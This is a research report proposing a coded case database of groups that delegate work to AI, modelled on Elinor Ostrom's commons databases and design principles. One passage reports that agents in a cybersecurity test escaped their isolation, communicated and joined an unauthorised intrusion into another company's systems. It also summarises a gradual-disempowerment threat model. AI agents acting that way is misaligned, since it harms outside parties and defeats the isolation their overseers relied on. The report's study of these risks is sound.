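# Building a coded case database of AI delegation on the model of commons research

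## Commons research and the problem of many people delegating to AI

Researchers on the commons study how groups manage fisheries, forests, irrigation canals and other resources that many people use at once. Since the 1980s they have turned many written case studies into coded databases, which record answers to the same questions about every case, and have used them to study which rules go with lasting and fair use. A similar database could help groups whose members hand tasks to AI systems, as people in software projects, universities and firms now do. Each person can direct and stop their own system, yet the group may lose control of something its members share. In this report, a delegation setting is a bounded group of people who hand tasks to AI systems under identifiable rules and who depend on something they share.

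An open-source software project, for example, publishes its code and lets outsiders propose changes. One of the project's maintainers, often a volunteer, must read each proposed change, or pull request, and decide whether to merge it. Suppose that two hundred contributors each start to use a coding agent, an AI system that can write and submit changes by itself. Each contributor can instruct their agent, switch it off or withdraw a request, but can't give the maintainers more time. If each contributor sends one extra request a month, and each request takes half an hour to review, then even though no contributor has acted unreasonably, the project needs a hundred more hours of reviewing a month.

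Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, asked 239 practitioners from 31 countries how they handle such requests. The respondents were open to AI-written changes but wanted a limited scope, a reason that fits the project, testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. The reviewer has to supply whatever is missing, a burden Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

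It is harder to say how heavy the burden is. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares activity in 2025 with a statistical estimate of what would have happened without AI. Weekly pull requests ran 6.80% above the estimate, and the share of one-time contributors' requests that maintainers merged ran 18.18% below it. The rise in requests is steady rather than overwhelming, and newcomers seem to bear a good part of the harm. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) covers requests that maintainers had labelled "slop", meaning poor work that people produce in bulk with AI. The typical request was small (one commit, two changed files), as in a baseline from before AI coding tools, and maintainers usually dealt with it in less than a day. A few very large requests pulled the averages up. Maintainers merged barely 1% of the slop requests, against 84.73% in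 the baseline, but a low rate is to be expected for requests they had already labelled slop.

A group can also lose the ability to change a rule that binds all its members. Suppose the maintainers decide next year that agents may no longer submit changes alone. Any contributor could comply at once, but by then the project may need the agents' output to keep up with its backlog, and whoever stops first falls behind those who carry on. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models how users who each delegate as suits them, without communication or common norms, could end up in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by continuing to delegate, whatever the others do, although all would do better by holding back together. Hila calls the result lock-in. This is theory, and open-source projects do not look locked in yet. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit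 the Use of AI, but [...]*, tracked 92 files that projects wrote solely to govern AI contributions. Projects created 84 of them in 2026 and had already revised 51% of the 92 at least once.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity as a whole could lose control in a comparable way. The paper's premise is that economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to run. On this account, AI that replaces that work and thought weakens both kinds of influence. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively. Trouble in one system spreads to others, as when firms turn economic power into political influence. If this process goes far enough, people can no longer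 command resources or influence outcomes, and the loss may be permanent. This can happen without any AI system rebelling, even while each one "successfully follows the local specification of its goals".

The argument depends on a forecast as well as a mechanism. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises this scenario and a related one, points out that such accounts assume, openly or tacitly, that AI will progress without interruption. Researchers could not use a database of groups with tens or hundreds of members to settle what will happen to whole economies, but they could use it to examine a smaller claim that is already open to observation, that people who each control their own AI system can together lose control of what they share. They could also study under which rules this happens. Kulveit and colleagues list measurement among their four kinds of response, but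 admit that many of the systems they worry about have no outside reference point to measure against.

### Common-pool resources and the prediction of ruin

In *Reformulating the Commons* (2000), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom describes a common-pool resource as one where keeping people out is difficult and whatever one person takes is no longer there for others. Her examples include groundwater, forests and grazing land, but also mainframe computers and the Internet. Reviewers' time fits this description fairly well. The half hour that goes into one request cannot go into another, and a project that invites changes from anyone cannot easily turn people away, although it can ban them. Baltes and colleagues, as summarised by Rahman and colleagues, already treat the combination of easy generation and laborious review as a commons problem.

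The ability to change a common rule is closer to a public good, since one member's use of it leaves no less for the rest. A public good benefits every member, whether or not they helped to provide it. Ostrom describes rule-making the same way. A group that wants to stop overuse needs people willing to write rules, and then people willing to monitor and punish, and at each stage everyone would rather leave the work to someone else. The lessons of fisheries and canals therefore apply more directly to reviewers' time than to the ability to change rules.

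The best-known prediction about shared resources is that users will ruin them. *Tragedy of Freedom in a Commons*, an excerpt from Hardin's 1968 essay, describes a pasture open to every herdsman. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, as do all the others, and Hardin concludes that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

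If an extra animal earns its owner *g* and costs the whole group *c*, shared equally among *n* herdsmen, the owner gains whenever *g* is greater than *c/n*, and the group loses whenever *c* is greater than *g*. So when *c* is between *g* and *ng*, each herdsman has good reason to add an animal even though it harms the group. This range widens as the number of users grows. A contributor with a coding agent faces a similar trade-off, because they get all the credit for a merged change but bear only a small share of the delay it causes everyone.

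Hardin's conclusion assumes that anyone may enter, that users act independently and do not talk, and that nobody can change the rules. Ostrom accepts his prediction where these assumptions hold, and mentions the collapse of the California sardine fishery. But many groups avoid ruin when users can talk and make rules. She reports Lam's comparison of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some governed by the farmers themselves and others by a national agency. After Lam allowed for differences such as size and terrain, the farmers' systems did better on physical condition, water supply and harvests, even though farmers tended to build with mud, trees and stones. Hardin later narrowed his claim in Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, where he wrote of the ruin of an "unmanaged commons".

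It is an open question whether AI delegation more closely resembles a farming commons or open-source software. The farmers in Ostrom's longest-lived cases worked the same plots year after year and expected their grandchildren to inherit them. Software contributors come and go, and people who will never meet again have less reason to keep a promise. Rahman and colleagues cite a finding that casual contributors made up 48.98% of contributors to popular projects on GitHub, the main hosting site for open-source code.

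### Eight design principles, and then eleven

Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, looked for what long-lasting institutions have in common. Their specific rules varied too much to be the common factor. For example, irrigators in Alicante bought water at a Sunday auction, while those in nearby Valencia took turns. She therefore identified eight more general features, which she called design principles. She called the list speculative, and because she had picked the cases for having endured, the list alone cannot show how often groups with the same features fail.

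*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) later split three of the principles into two each, making eleven in total. The Japanese example below comes from that review, and the others come from Ostrom's book.

| Principle | Example from fishing or irrigation | Split of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clearly defined boundaries | In eastern Spain, a farmer's right to irrigation water depends on a particular plot of land. | 1A: who may use the resource. 1B: where the resource begins and ends. |
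| 2. Rules that fit local conditions and match what people put in | In one Philippine irrigation federation, the three associations that supply 48% of the labour and materials receive 55% of the water. | 2A: rules fit local conditions. 2B: benefits are in proportion to contributions. |
| 3. Collective choice: most people under the rules can help to change them | In Japan's Nishikanbara district, groups of water users take part in modifying their daily operating rules. | None |
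| 4. Monitoring | In Alanya, Turkey, fishers take turns at fishing sites, and those with most to lose from a cheat can spot one at little cost. | 4A and 4B, in two versions (see below) |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Philippine irrigation associations can suspend or expel members who break the by-laws, and can confiscate their land. | None |
| 6. Quick, cheap ways to settle conflicts | Spanish irrigation communities have had their own courts for centuries. | None |
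| 7. Outside authorities accept the group's right to organise | Inshore fishers may be able to enforce their own rules on access and gear if officials recognise those rules. | None |
| 8. Nested layers, for larger systems | Spanish irrigators organise at three or four levels, each inside the next. | None |

The splits are useful because a case can meet one half of a principle without meeting the other. The members of a software project may know exactly who has the right to merge code (1A) without having settled which tasks reviewers should spend their time on (1B).

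Monitoring needs more care because Cox and colleagues divide it in two ways. When they coded their 77 cases, 4A meant that monitors exist and 4B that the monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. In the revised list at the end of the article, 4A means that monitors watch the users and 4B that they watch the resource, and both sets of monitors must answer to the users. Anyone who borrows the label 4B therefore has to choose between two meanings. The later version is probably more informative for AI delegation, because a project may check every contributor's statement about AI use without tracking how many hours its reviewers have left.

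### From a sentence to a coded answer

Coding means turning texts about a case into answers to fixed questions. A codebook lists the questions, the permitted answers, and the evidence needed for each answer. Cox and colleagues coded a principle as 1 if the text gave evidence that it held, coded it as 0 if the text gave evidence that it did not hold, and left it blank if the text didn't address it or was too vague.

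In a quoted passage on village fisheries, Pinkerton and Weinstein write that "Exclusion of outsiders from fishing space was the main mechanism" by which villagers controlled fishing effort. Principle 1A concerns whether the people with a right to fish form a clearly defined group. A coder would probably enter 1, because villagers who keep outsiders out must have some way of telling who is an outsider. A stricter coder might object that the line could be blurred in practice, so the codebook should specify in advance whether evidence of exclusion is enough. Principle 1B concerns the limits of the fishing ground, which the words "fishing space" only hint at, so that entry stays blank. The entries for sanctions, courts and the state of the fish stock stay blank too. Coders must never change a blank to a 0, because an author's silence about guards is no evidence that a village had none.

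Once coders have done this for dozens or hundreds of cases, researchers can look for patterns across them in a large-N comparison. Cox and colleagues had 63 cases with entries for both user boundaries and success or failure, and the two entries matched in 53 of them.

A single case study can follow events closely and explain how a rule worked in one place, but it cannot show which of a thriving project's hundreds of features made it thrive. Comparing cases also reveals similarities that the details hide. Hora and colleagues found ten kinds of countermeasure against AI slop, including closing pull requests aggressively, banning users and refusing fully autonomous agents. Within one project, these look like unrelated rules. In a codebook, a ban on autonomous agents relates to boundaries, and a ban on a user who has ignored two warnings counts as a graduated sanction.

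Tests of AI models in isolation can show how a coding agent handles a task, but they leave out the group, including maintainers who might run out of time. In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that agents which each behave well can still produce unsafe results together when they share finite resources. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) opens with a more dramatic incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, which were supposed to work in isolation, found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those agents went beyond their assigned tasks, so the case differs from one in which every system does as its user asks, but it shows how much a test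 can miss when it treats agents one at a time.

Törnberg's remedy is to run experiments that put matched populations of agents under different rules and compare the results. An experimenter who assigns the rules can learn what they cause. A database of real groups gives weaker evidence about what rules cause, since groups often adopt rules because they are already in trouble. But it records the rules real people follow in practice, and the consequences they live with, over months or years.

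### What already exists for AI delegation

Searches up to early December 2026 found no database that codes AI delegation settings for both their rules and their outcomes. Several research projects have started from the rules, mostly written ones. Hora and colleagues classified 281 AI policies on six dimensions. Two of them coded the same sample and agreed on 162 of 180 answers. The team has not studied what the policies do, but offers the collection to others for that purpose. *You can contribute if you* (2026) draws on the policies of 209 projects. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (2026) codes governance arrangements in 50 code repositories, and *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) does something similar for AI rules at 20 Australian universities.

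*The CASE Framework* (2026) starts from a coded collection of incidents involving AI agents. Because the collection contains only failures, it cannot show whether a rule missing from them was present in successful cases. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) includes working systems in its 20 interview-based case studies, but each case is an organisation's use of an agent, not a group with something shared to protect. Garrido-Merchán's *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest in vocabulary, sorting institutions by Ostrom's eight principles. However, its shared resources are the data, computing power and models used to build AI, and delegation is not its subject.

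Chen and colleagues, whose study Rahman and colleagues cite, come closest to linking rules with outcomes. They found that code repositories with explicit AI policies also had more disclosure of AI use, richer discussion in review, and differences in code quality. As Rahman and colleagues report it, the finding concerns whether a repository has adopted a policy. It does not separate monitoring from sanctions, or either from members' power to change the rules, and it covers only software. A coded database of AI delegation is still a proposal, but it can use parts that others have already tried: Ostrom's principles, the coding rules of Cox and colleagues, and the software researchers' policy collections.

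## How commons researchers built their case databases

In spring 1985 the US National Research Council held a conference on shared resources in Annapolis. Participants presented so many case studies that Ostrom began to list, day by day, the variables that recurred in them. Fenton Martin then compiled a bibliography from those papers and the cases they cited, and to everyone's surprise it grew to more than a thousand entries. *Trabajar juntos* (Poteete, Janssen and Ostrom 2012), the Spanish edition of *Working Together*, describes how a team at Indiana University turned this literature into a database, known as the Common-Pool Resource (CPR) project.

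The team needed two years of reading and discussion to design its forms. Members drafted each section by going back and forth between theory and a first set of cases, then checked whether the questions still made sense for other countries and other kinds of resource. Because they kept all the texts in one large archive, they could easily look things up again, and they went on revising the forms after coding had begun. The revisions made the final answers more reliable, but the team had to reread and recode finished studies.

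Most of the literature was unusable. The team went through some 1,600 case studies and ended with 86 coded cases. A team member filled in a six-page screening form for each source that looked promising. A source passed if its author had done substantial fieldwork and if it covered the users, their strategies, the state of the resource, and whether any rules in use limited the harvest. The team read more than 450 documents to learn enough about 47 irrigation systems, and several hundred more to cover 30 coastal fisheries.

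Even the good studies left many questions unanswered. Where possible, the team combined several sources on one case, and it sought out unpublished work to avoid depending on what journals published. It also sent completed forms to the original researchers and asked them to correct mistakes and fill gaps. This made the existing answers more reliable but filled few gaps, because researchers who hadn't been interested in a question during their fieldwork usually had no notes on it. A database of AI delegation would probably have the same problem, since a maintainer can correct a coder's reading of a rule but is unlikely to remember how many hours the reviewers worked two years ago.

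### Eleven forms and 455 questions

The team set out its method in the *CPR Coding Manual* (Ostrom, Agrawal and colleagues, 1989). Bernstein, Mancha-Cisneros and colleagues counted 358 pages, 11 forms and 455 questions in the manual (*Mapping Ostrom’s common-pool resource systems coding handbook to the coupled infrastructure systems*, 2019).

The forms are nested. For an imaginary fishing village with a lagoon, a location form would describe the village and its surroundings, and an appropriation resource form would describe the lagoon ("appropriation" is the project's word for taking something from a resource). Other forms would cover what the fishers do there and their subgroups, such as those who may set fixed nets and those who may only use a line. Still others would record the rules that apply to them and the organisations that make or enforce those rules. If the village also had a forest,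 the coder would describe it as a second resource in the same location.

Individual questions are often very simple. One is "What is the distribution of rainfall in this location?", and the coder chooses between answers such as rain throughout the year and rain concentrated in certain seasons. Another is "Are there specialized staff or workers to undertake maintenance?" Two coders who disagree about whether an irrigation system is well run can still agree on whether it has maintenance staff, which is much of the reason for asking so many small questions.

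The subgroup is probably the manual's most useful idea for studying AI delegation. Its members have similar rights and duties, depend equally on the resource, face the same changes in supply, and take similar amounts. They need not have organised themselves or even met. If they have a way of making decisions together, the coder records an organisation separately. A researcher can therefore code groups that never managed to cooperate alongside groups that did, whereas a database of organisations would leave out the failures. In the software project of the previous section, the contributors who may submit changes but not merge them could count as a subgroup even if they have never exchanged a message.

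Once the cases were in one format, researchers could notice what was missing from all of them, which no single case study could have revealed. Schlager examined 44 subgroups in the 30 fisheries. Several had effective rules to stop fishers' gear from interfering with other people's, or to share out the good fishing spots, but none had limited how much fish its members took.

Ostrom's design principles came from the database only indirectly, although SES Library's *Resources*, a page for researchers at Arizona State University, presents the CPR database as their basis. Ostrom spent much of a sabbatical in Bielefeld rereading cases and rerunning statistics in search of specific rules associated with long survival. She gave up on specific rules, returned to the original texts, and worked out more general concepts that the coding forms did not contain. She could not have worked out these concepts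 if the team had kept only the coded answers. She then sent her draft to the researchers who had done the case studies so that they could correct it.

### Nepal's canals, the world's forests and a database of theories

Three later databases adapted the CPR project's forms or built on its ideas. The figures for the first three databases in the table come from Poteete and colleagues, and those for the fourth come from a survey of databases in the supplement to *Challenges and opportunities in coding the Commons* (Ratajczyk and colleagues, 2016).

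| Database | Unit | Size | How researchers collect the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPR project | A shared resource and the subgroups that use it | 86 cases | They code existing case studies. |
| Nepal Irrigation Institutions and Systems (NIIS) | An irrigation system in Nepal | 236 systems and 274 observations at the end of 2008 | They code existing studies and fill the gaps on short field visits. |
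| International Forestry Resources and Institutions (IFRI) | A forest and the groups that use it | 350 forests at 241 sites in 17 countries in July 2009 | A network of research centres does new fieldwork and returns every three to five years. |
| Social-Ecological Systems Meta-Analysis Database (SESMAD) | A resource together with the people who use and govern it | 9 public cases and 125 variables around 2016 | They code cases, and users can propose their own. |

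NIIS began almost by accident, when Ostrom went to Nepal in 1988 to study decentralisation and came home with about 50 case studies of irrigation systems. Her team adapted the CPR forms and eventually gathered more than a hundred documents. After the first round of coding, so many answers were missing, even from very good studies, that only a handful of cases would have been complete enough for statistical analysis. Team members therefore travelled to Nepal to fill the gaps, check earlier answers and add new systems.

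The team went mostly to places it could reach, since parts of Nepal had no roads. A later joint project with an agricultural institute in Chitwan concentrated on that district, which accounts for 67 of the 236 systems. Nobody had a full list of Nepal's irrigation systems, so the team could not draw a random sample or tell how far its own sample differed from the whole. The early database held 104 systems built and run by farmers and only 23 run by the government, so in 1993 the team visited and added 23 more government systems.

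Lam compared 150 systems and found that those governed by farmers performed better. Who governed the system explained more of the difference in performance than any other variable Lam tried, including physical size, terrain and the number of farmers. Joshi and colleagues later found the same advantage for farmers' systems in a set of 229. This is reassuring, but it isn't an independent test because the larger set grew out of the smaller one.

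IFRI started in 1992, when Marilyn Hoskins of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization asked the Indiana researchers to adapt their databases to forests. IFRI teams collect all their data themselves. They measure trees in randomly chosen plots and fill in separate forms for each forest, each product and each user group. A user group is a set of people with the same rights and duties in the forest. Finding out who has which rights takes some skill. If only young people gather fruit, their elders may have no right to it or may just have no time. IFRI runs training every year so that teams in different countries ask which explanation is correct.

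Comparing forests in different ecological zones was harder. Tree counts and trunk widths can mislead, because they differ between a healthy dry forest and a healthy rainforest. The designers had followed early advice and added two simpler questions. They asked the forester who supervised the measurements how the forest compared with others in the same zone, and they asked the forest's users whether it was getting better or worse. These judgements made the first large international comparisons possible. A database of AI delegation will need similar judgements, since a three-day wait for a review may be short for an operating system but long for a small website tool.

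By July 2009, IFRI teams had visited 80 of their 241 sites at least twice, so they could study change over time as well as differences between places. In one of the broader comparisons, Coleman and Steed studied 100 forests in 14 countries to learn when local users monitor one another. The strongest factor was whether users had a right to harvest some of the forest's products, which gave them something to lose if the forest declined.

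SESMAD, at Dartmouth College, stores theories as well as cases. Its *CBNRM design principles* (community-based natural resource management) turns the design principles into eleven variables and gives the value of each that should favour success, such as "High" for participation in rule-making. The theory links these variables to the final outcome, the condition of the resource, through two intermediate outcomes: whether outsiders stay out and whether users follow the rules. A researcher can then see where a case departs from the theory. For example, a group may have monitors and sanctions that everybody ignores, or it may follow its rules and still lose its fish, perhaps because the rules are wrong.

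This is a good way to write down a theory before testing it, although SESMAD adds that nobody has yet combined the principles into one causal account. SESMAD had nine public cases, too few to settle much about eleven variables, let alone 125, so it offered much more structure than evidence.

### The cost of collecting many cases

*Bridging the Qualitative-Quantitative Divide* (Poteete and Ostrom, 2005) compares three strategies for building a large database from detailed qualitative research. One or a few researchers can do all the fieldwork themselves, a team can code existing studies, or a network of researchers can share the fieldwork.

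A small team that does its own fieldwork has the most control over what it measures, but soon runs out of time and money. From 1993 to 1997, three universities jointly studied three fisheries in north-eastern Nigeria. They surveyed 1,316 heads of household in 66 randomly chosen villages, so they could generalise with some confidence about those fisheries, though not about others. A partnership in Tanzania covered 38 shared resources in 12 villages, but it was so short of time that it replaced its more careful qualitative methods with quick group exercises.

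Coding existing studies costs far less and can cover the whole world, but the original researchers used different definitions and asked different questions. Coders can fill in a loosely defined variable for most cases, but they learn little from it. The CPR project chose precise definitions, which leave more blanks. The sample also reflects where scholars like to work. In Pagdee, Kim and Daugherty's study of community forestry, two-thirds of the cases came from Asia. Researchers can use such a database to find patterns worth explaining, but not to estimate how common a pattern is.

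A network can collect comparable data in many countries and return to the same places if donors fund it for long enough. IFRI grew from four centres to twelve because several donors supported it for more than ten years. Poteete and colleagues think IFRI would have reached no further than the smaller partnerships if the money had stopped after five years. A network also needs common forms. CGIAR, an alliance with fifteen agricultural research centres, has supported much work on shared resources without a common protocol or database, and its members have struggled to combine their findings. Even with common forms, IFRI's researchers for years published mainly on their own countries, partly because they understood those data best and wanted to influence policy at home.

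Poteete and colleagues examined articles on the management of natural resources published between 1990 and 2004. Only 12.0% of the articles by single authors had thirty or more observations, compared with 27.8% of those by two or more. But they found no clear link between the number of authors and the geographical range of a study. Collaborators tend to be people who already study the same country.

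The NIIS team's mixture of methods looks most promising for AI delegation. Open-source projects publish many of their rules, change requests and arguments, so coders can begin by reading, much as the CPR team did, and then interview maintainers about whatever the record leaves out. Firms are likely to publish much less, so coders would have to rely mostly on interviews there. A database that relied on public records alone would become a database of open-source software.

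### Why the databases are hard to combine

NIIS and IFRI both descend from the CPR forms, but the three databases are not easy to combine. For example, CPR and NIIS define a subgroup differently, so their subgroup counts aren't comparable. The CPR project required members of a subgroup to have similar rights, dependence on the resource, exposure to changes in supply, and harvests. The NIIS team required only similar rights and duties. It had a good reason for the change, because it wanted to study what happens when people with equal rights have unequal needs. Suppose that forty farmers have equal rights to a canal, but half of them also own wells and hardly need it. NIIS would record one subgroup of forty, but the CPR definition would not allow this, because the farmers don't depend equally on the canal.

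Researchers who use the same framework can also apply it differently. A framework here is a general list of the elements to look for in a case, such as actors, rules and resources. Thiel and colleagues (2015) studied 20 publications that used Ostrom's later framework for social-ecological systems. Bernstein and colleagues report that Thiel's team found little consistency in how researchers applied the framework or measured its categories. For example, two researchers can both record "monitoring" when one means a paid guard and the other means a neighbour who notices by chance what others are doing.

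Bernstein and colleagues tried to connect the original manual to a newer framework. The manual is based on a framework from the early 1980s that centres on people's decisions and the rules around them. The newer one describes a shared resource as linked parts: the resource, its users, the shared rules and physical works, and the people who provide those rules and works. The nine authors printed the manual and cut it into strips with one question on each. At monthly four-hour meetings, they discussed each strip and taped it to the matching part of a diagram on a whiteboard. If anyone disagreed, they put the question aside, and they later took the unresolved questions to two of the newer framework's developers. The work took two years.

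Researchers placed most questions without much argument, even though the manual was then nearly thirty years old. Only one of the 455 questions concerns how the use of one resource affects another. Some questions were hard to place because one person can have two roles. A farmer who belongs to the association that writes the rules and also patrols the canal could be classed as providing the rules or as part of how they work. A maintainer who writes a project's AI policy and also rejects the requests that break it would be hard to classify for the same reason.

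The old questions about technology were the weakest. One of them, "Is there new technology introduced?", did not distinguish equipment that one user owns from equipment that all users share. In a database of AI delegation, the answer would be yes for every case, so the question would be useless. Bernstein and colleagues propose splitting it into one question about private technology and one about public technology. A database of AI delegation would need that split, because a coding agent that belongs to one contributor and an AI reviewer that serves the whole project may have opposite effects.

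All nine authors came from the same research tradition, which they admit may have biased their decisions. They also sorted only questions, so someone would still have to go back to the cases and answer the revised questions to combine databases.

### Decisions to make before the first case

The easiest way to protect against such problems is to record the parts of a definition separately. A codebook can have separate questions about what rights contributors have, how much they depend on the project, and how many requests they send, instead of one question about whether some of them form a subgroup. A later researcher could then apply the CPR definition, the NIIS definition or a new one without rereading everything. IFRI's forms already work somewhat like this, since they include several measures of the same concept. The drawback is a longer form, and 455 questions is already a lot for a coder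 to answer.

IFRI also offers a sensible way to keep the form from growing indefinitely. All its centres answer a common core of questions and may add their own. The network meets every two years and usually discusses an important change at one or more meetings before adopting it. A database of AI delegation could have core questions that fit software projects, universities and firms, with a supplement for each.

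A database of AI delegation would have to move faster, however. The irrigators Ostrom studied had kept some of their rules for centuries, so spending two years on the forms did little harm. Most of the AI policies that Hora and colleagues collected were written in 2026, and about half had already been revised. After two years of design, a team might begin coding rules that no longer existed. It would do better to start with a short form and a few cases, and to save a dated copy of every policy and discussion on the day a coder first reads it. Like the CPR team's archive, these copies would let coders go back when the questions change. Coders should also record the codebook version with each answer, so that researchers can tell a change in the rules from a change in the question.

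The CPR team went through nearly ten documents for each irrigation system it could use. At that rate, a hundred cases would require reading about a thousand documents, not counting the work of coding cases a second time to check them. Software projects may need fewer documents because so much of their record is in one place, but a long argument about a single rule can run to hundreds of messages.

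Finally, the builders should decide early what they will publish. When Ratajczyk and colleagues did their survey, anyone could consult the CPR cases and the original codebook, but the NIIS and IFRI cases were not public. Outsiders could read what researchers had concluded about those canals and forests but could not recode the cases. Interviews with firms will raise the same problem, since managers may speak only on condition that their answers stay private. The team may get permission to publish the coded answers without names if it asks before the interview, but years later it may be unable to find the person who could agree.

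## What the coded cases show about Ostrom's design principles

Ostrom derived her principles from cases whose outcomes she already knew, so a fair test needed other evidence. Cox and colleagues considered only studies published after her book. They searched academic databases, journals and Indiana University's library on the commons, followed up citations, and ended with 91 studies. They scored each study's support for the principles from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Most of the criticism was theoretical. Nine abstract studies averaged 2.33, while the 46 detailed case studies averaged 3.85. The 60 studies that set out to test the principles averaged 3.60, slightly below the 3.97 for the 31 that never mentioned them, so researchers testing the principles don't seem to have favoured them.

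These scores describe whole studies, so Cox and colleagues also coded 77 individual cases, all from the detailed studies. A case was one area in which one or more communities managed a single resource or several closely related ones. One place could supply two cases if a study covered periods before and after important changes. For example, a community might have managed its forest well for a long time but struggled once timber markets arrived.

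The coders counted a case as a success if its author reported successful long-term environmental management, and as a failure if the author reported a clear breakdown of collective action and management. They left the outcome blank if the author was ambiguous or described conflicting results. They followed the author's judgement even when their own impression differed.

The table below rearranges their counts. Each row covers only the cases with an entry for both the principle and the outcome.

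| Principle | Successes among cases with it | Successes among cases without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. Clear user boundaries | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| 1B. Clear resource boundaries | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| 2A. Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 2B. Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 3. Collective choice | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
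| 4A. Monitors exist | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| 4B. Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| 6. Ways to settle conflicts | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| 7. Right to organise | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| 8. Nested layers | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

For each of the eleven principles, success was more common in cases where the principle was present than in cases where it was absent. Chance alone would produce a link this strong less than 5% of the time for ten of the principles, and 6.5% of the time for nested layers. The link looks strongest for accountable monitors and for benefits in proportion to contributions, but only 22 of the 77 cases had the entries needed to judge proportional benefits.

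The ranking of the principles is less certain than the overall direction. *Design Principles are not Blue Prints, but are They Robust?* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomas 2009), an earlier version of the review, used 112 studies and accepted each study's own measure of success. It counted 44 cases for the principle on conflict resolution and 2 against. A year later, with a different selection and a stricter measure of success, the same team counted 32 for and 10 against. The principle fell from among the best supported to among the moderately supported, although Ostrom's wording had not changed.

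### From single principles to combinations

Testing one principle at a time can mislead because the principles tend to occur together. A village with accountable monitors probably also knows who its members are, so its clear boundaries could look effective only because they accompany good monitoring.

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of the 77 cases to study the principles in combination. They kept 25 forests, 24 irrigation systems and 20 fisheries, and assigned three coders to each case. They also defined success more strictly, counting a case as a success only if it showed no ecological decline and no problems of conflict or trust. By this standard 39 cases succeeded and 30 failed, and the success rate was almost the same for each kind of resource.

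Successful cases averaged 8.7 principles and failed cases averaged 4.3. Among cases with fewer than six principles, 30% of the irrigation systems, 20% of the forests and none of the fisheries succeeded. These counts partly reflect how fully an author described a place, since a principle the author never mentioned could not be counted, but a gap of more than four principles is still large.

The results for cases with nearly all the principles are inconsistent. Baggio and colleagues write that cases with ten or eleven principles always succeeded, but their table for cases with more than nine gives success rates of 86% for irrigation, 83% for forestry and 100% for fisheries. If the table is right, at least one irrigation system and one forest failed with ten or more principles. Their claim may cover only the cases without missing answers, where successes and failures separated much more cleanly,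 but they do not explain the difference, so it would be unwise to quote either figure as a guarantee.

Missing data were a serious problem. Only 27 of the 69 cases had an entry for every principle and for success. The gaps were worst in the fisheries. In 13 of the 20 fishery cases, coders could not tell whether monitors answered to the users, and in 12 they could not tell whether sanctions were graduated.

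### How qualitative comparative analysis works

Baggio and colleagues analysed the combinations with qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method the sociologist Charles Ragin developed for comparing cases. QCA uses Boolean logic ("and", "or" and "not") to find which combinations of conditions occur with an outcome, whereas most statistical methods estimate how much each variable adds to it.

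A researcher might compare 25 fishing villages on two conditions, clear user boundaries and monitoring. The researcher would sort the villages into a truth table with one row for each possible combination of the conditions.

| Clear user boundaries | Monitoring | Villages | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 |
| Yes | No | 6 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| No | No | 5 | 0 |

A condition is sufficient if success follows whenever it is present. Boundaries and monitoring together are close to sufficient, because 9 of the 10 villages with both succeeded. This share, 0.9, is the combination's consistency. Its coverage is the share of all successes that it accounts for, here 9 of 12, or 0.75. A combination can have high consistency and low coverage if villages with it nearly always succeed but most successful villages succeeded without it.

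A condition is necessary if it is present in every success. Monitoring is nearly necessary in this example, since 11 of the 12 successful villages had it. It isn't sufficient by itself, because 3 of the 14 villages with monitoring failed.

The researcher next sets a minimum consistency, say 0.8. Only the row with both conditions passes, so the result is "boundaries and monitoring". Suppose instead that all four villages with monitoring but no clear boundaries had succeeded. Both rows with monitoring would then pass, and since they differ only in their boundaries, boundaries would make no difference. The researcher can write this as BM + bM = M, where a capital letter means a condition is present, a small letter means it is absent, and the plus sign means "or". Software repeats this step on larger tables until it can't shorten the result any further.

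A truth table with two conditions has four rows, but one with eleven has 2¹¹, or 2,048. The 27 complete cases could fill at most 27 of them, and a single coding mistake could move a row's only case to another row. A researcher has no evidence about the empty rows and must either leave them out or make assumptions about them.

### The combinations that went with success

For all three resources together, the analysis of complete cases produced four successful combinations of principles. Most of them shared clear resource boundaries, proportional benefits, accountable monitors and a way to settle conflicts. Each also had five or six other principles, one of which was always clear user boundaries. A typical successful combination therefore contained nine or ten of the eleven principles.

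One of the four looks odd because it lacks active monitoring, even though the shared core includes accountable monitors, and monitors have to exist to be accountable. Perhaps some cases had monitors who did too little to count as active, or the coders read the two questions differently. A codebook for AI delegation could avoid this inconsistency by asking who the monitors answer to only after the coder has confirmed that monitors exist.

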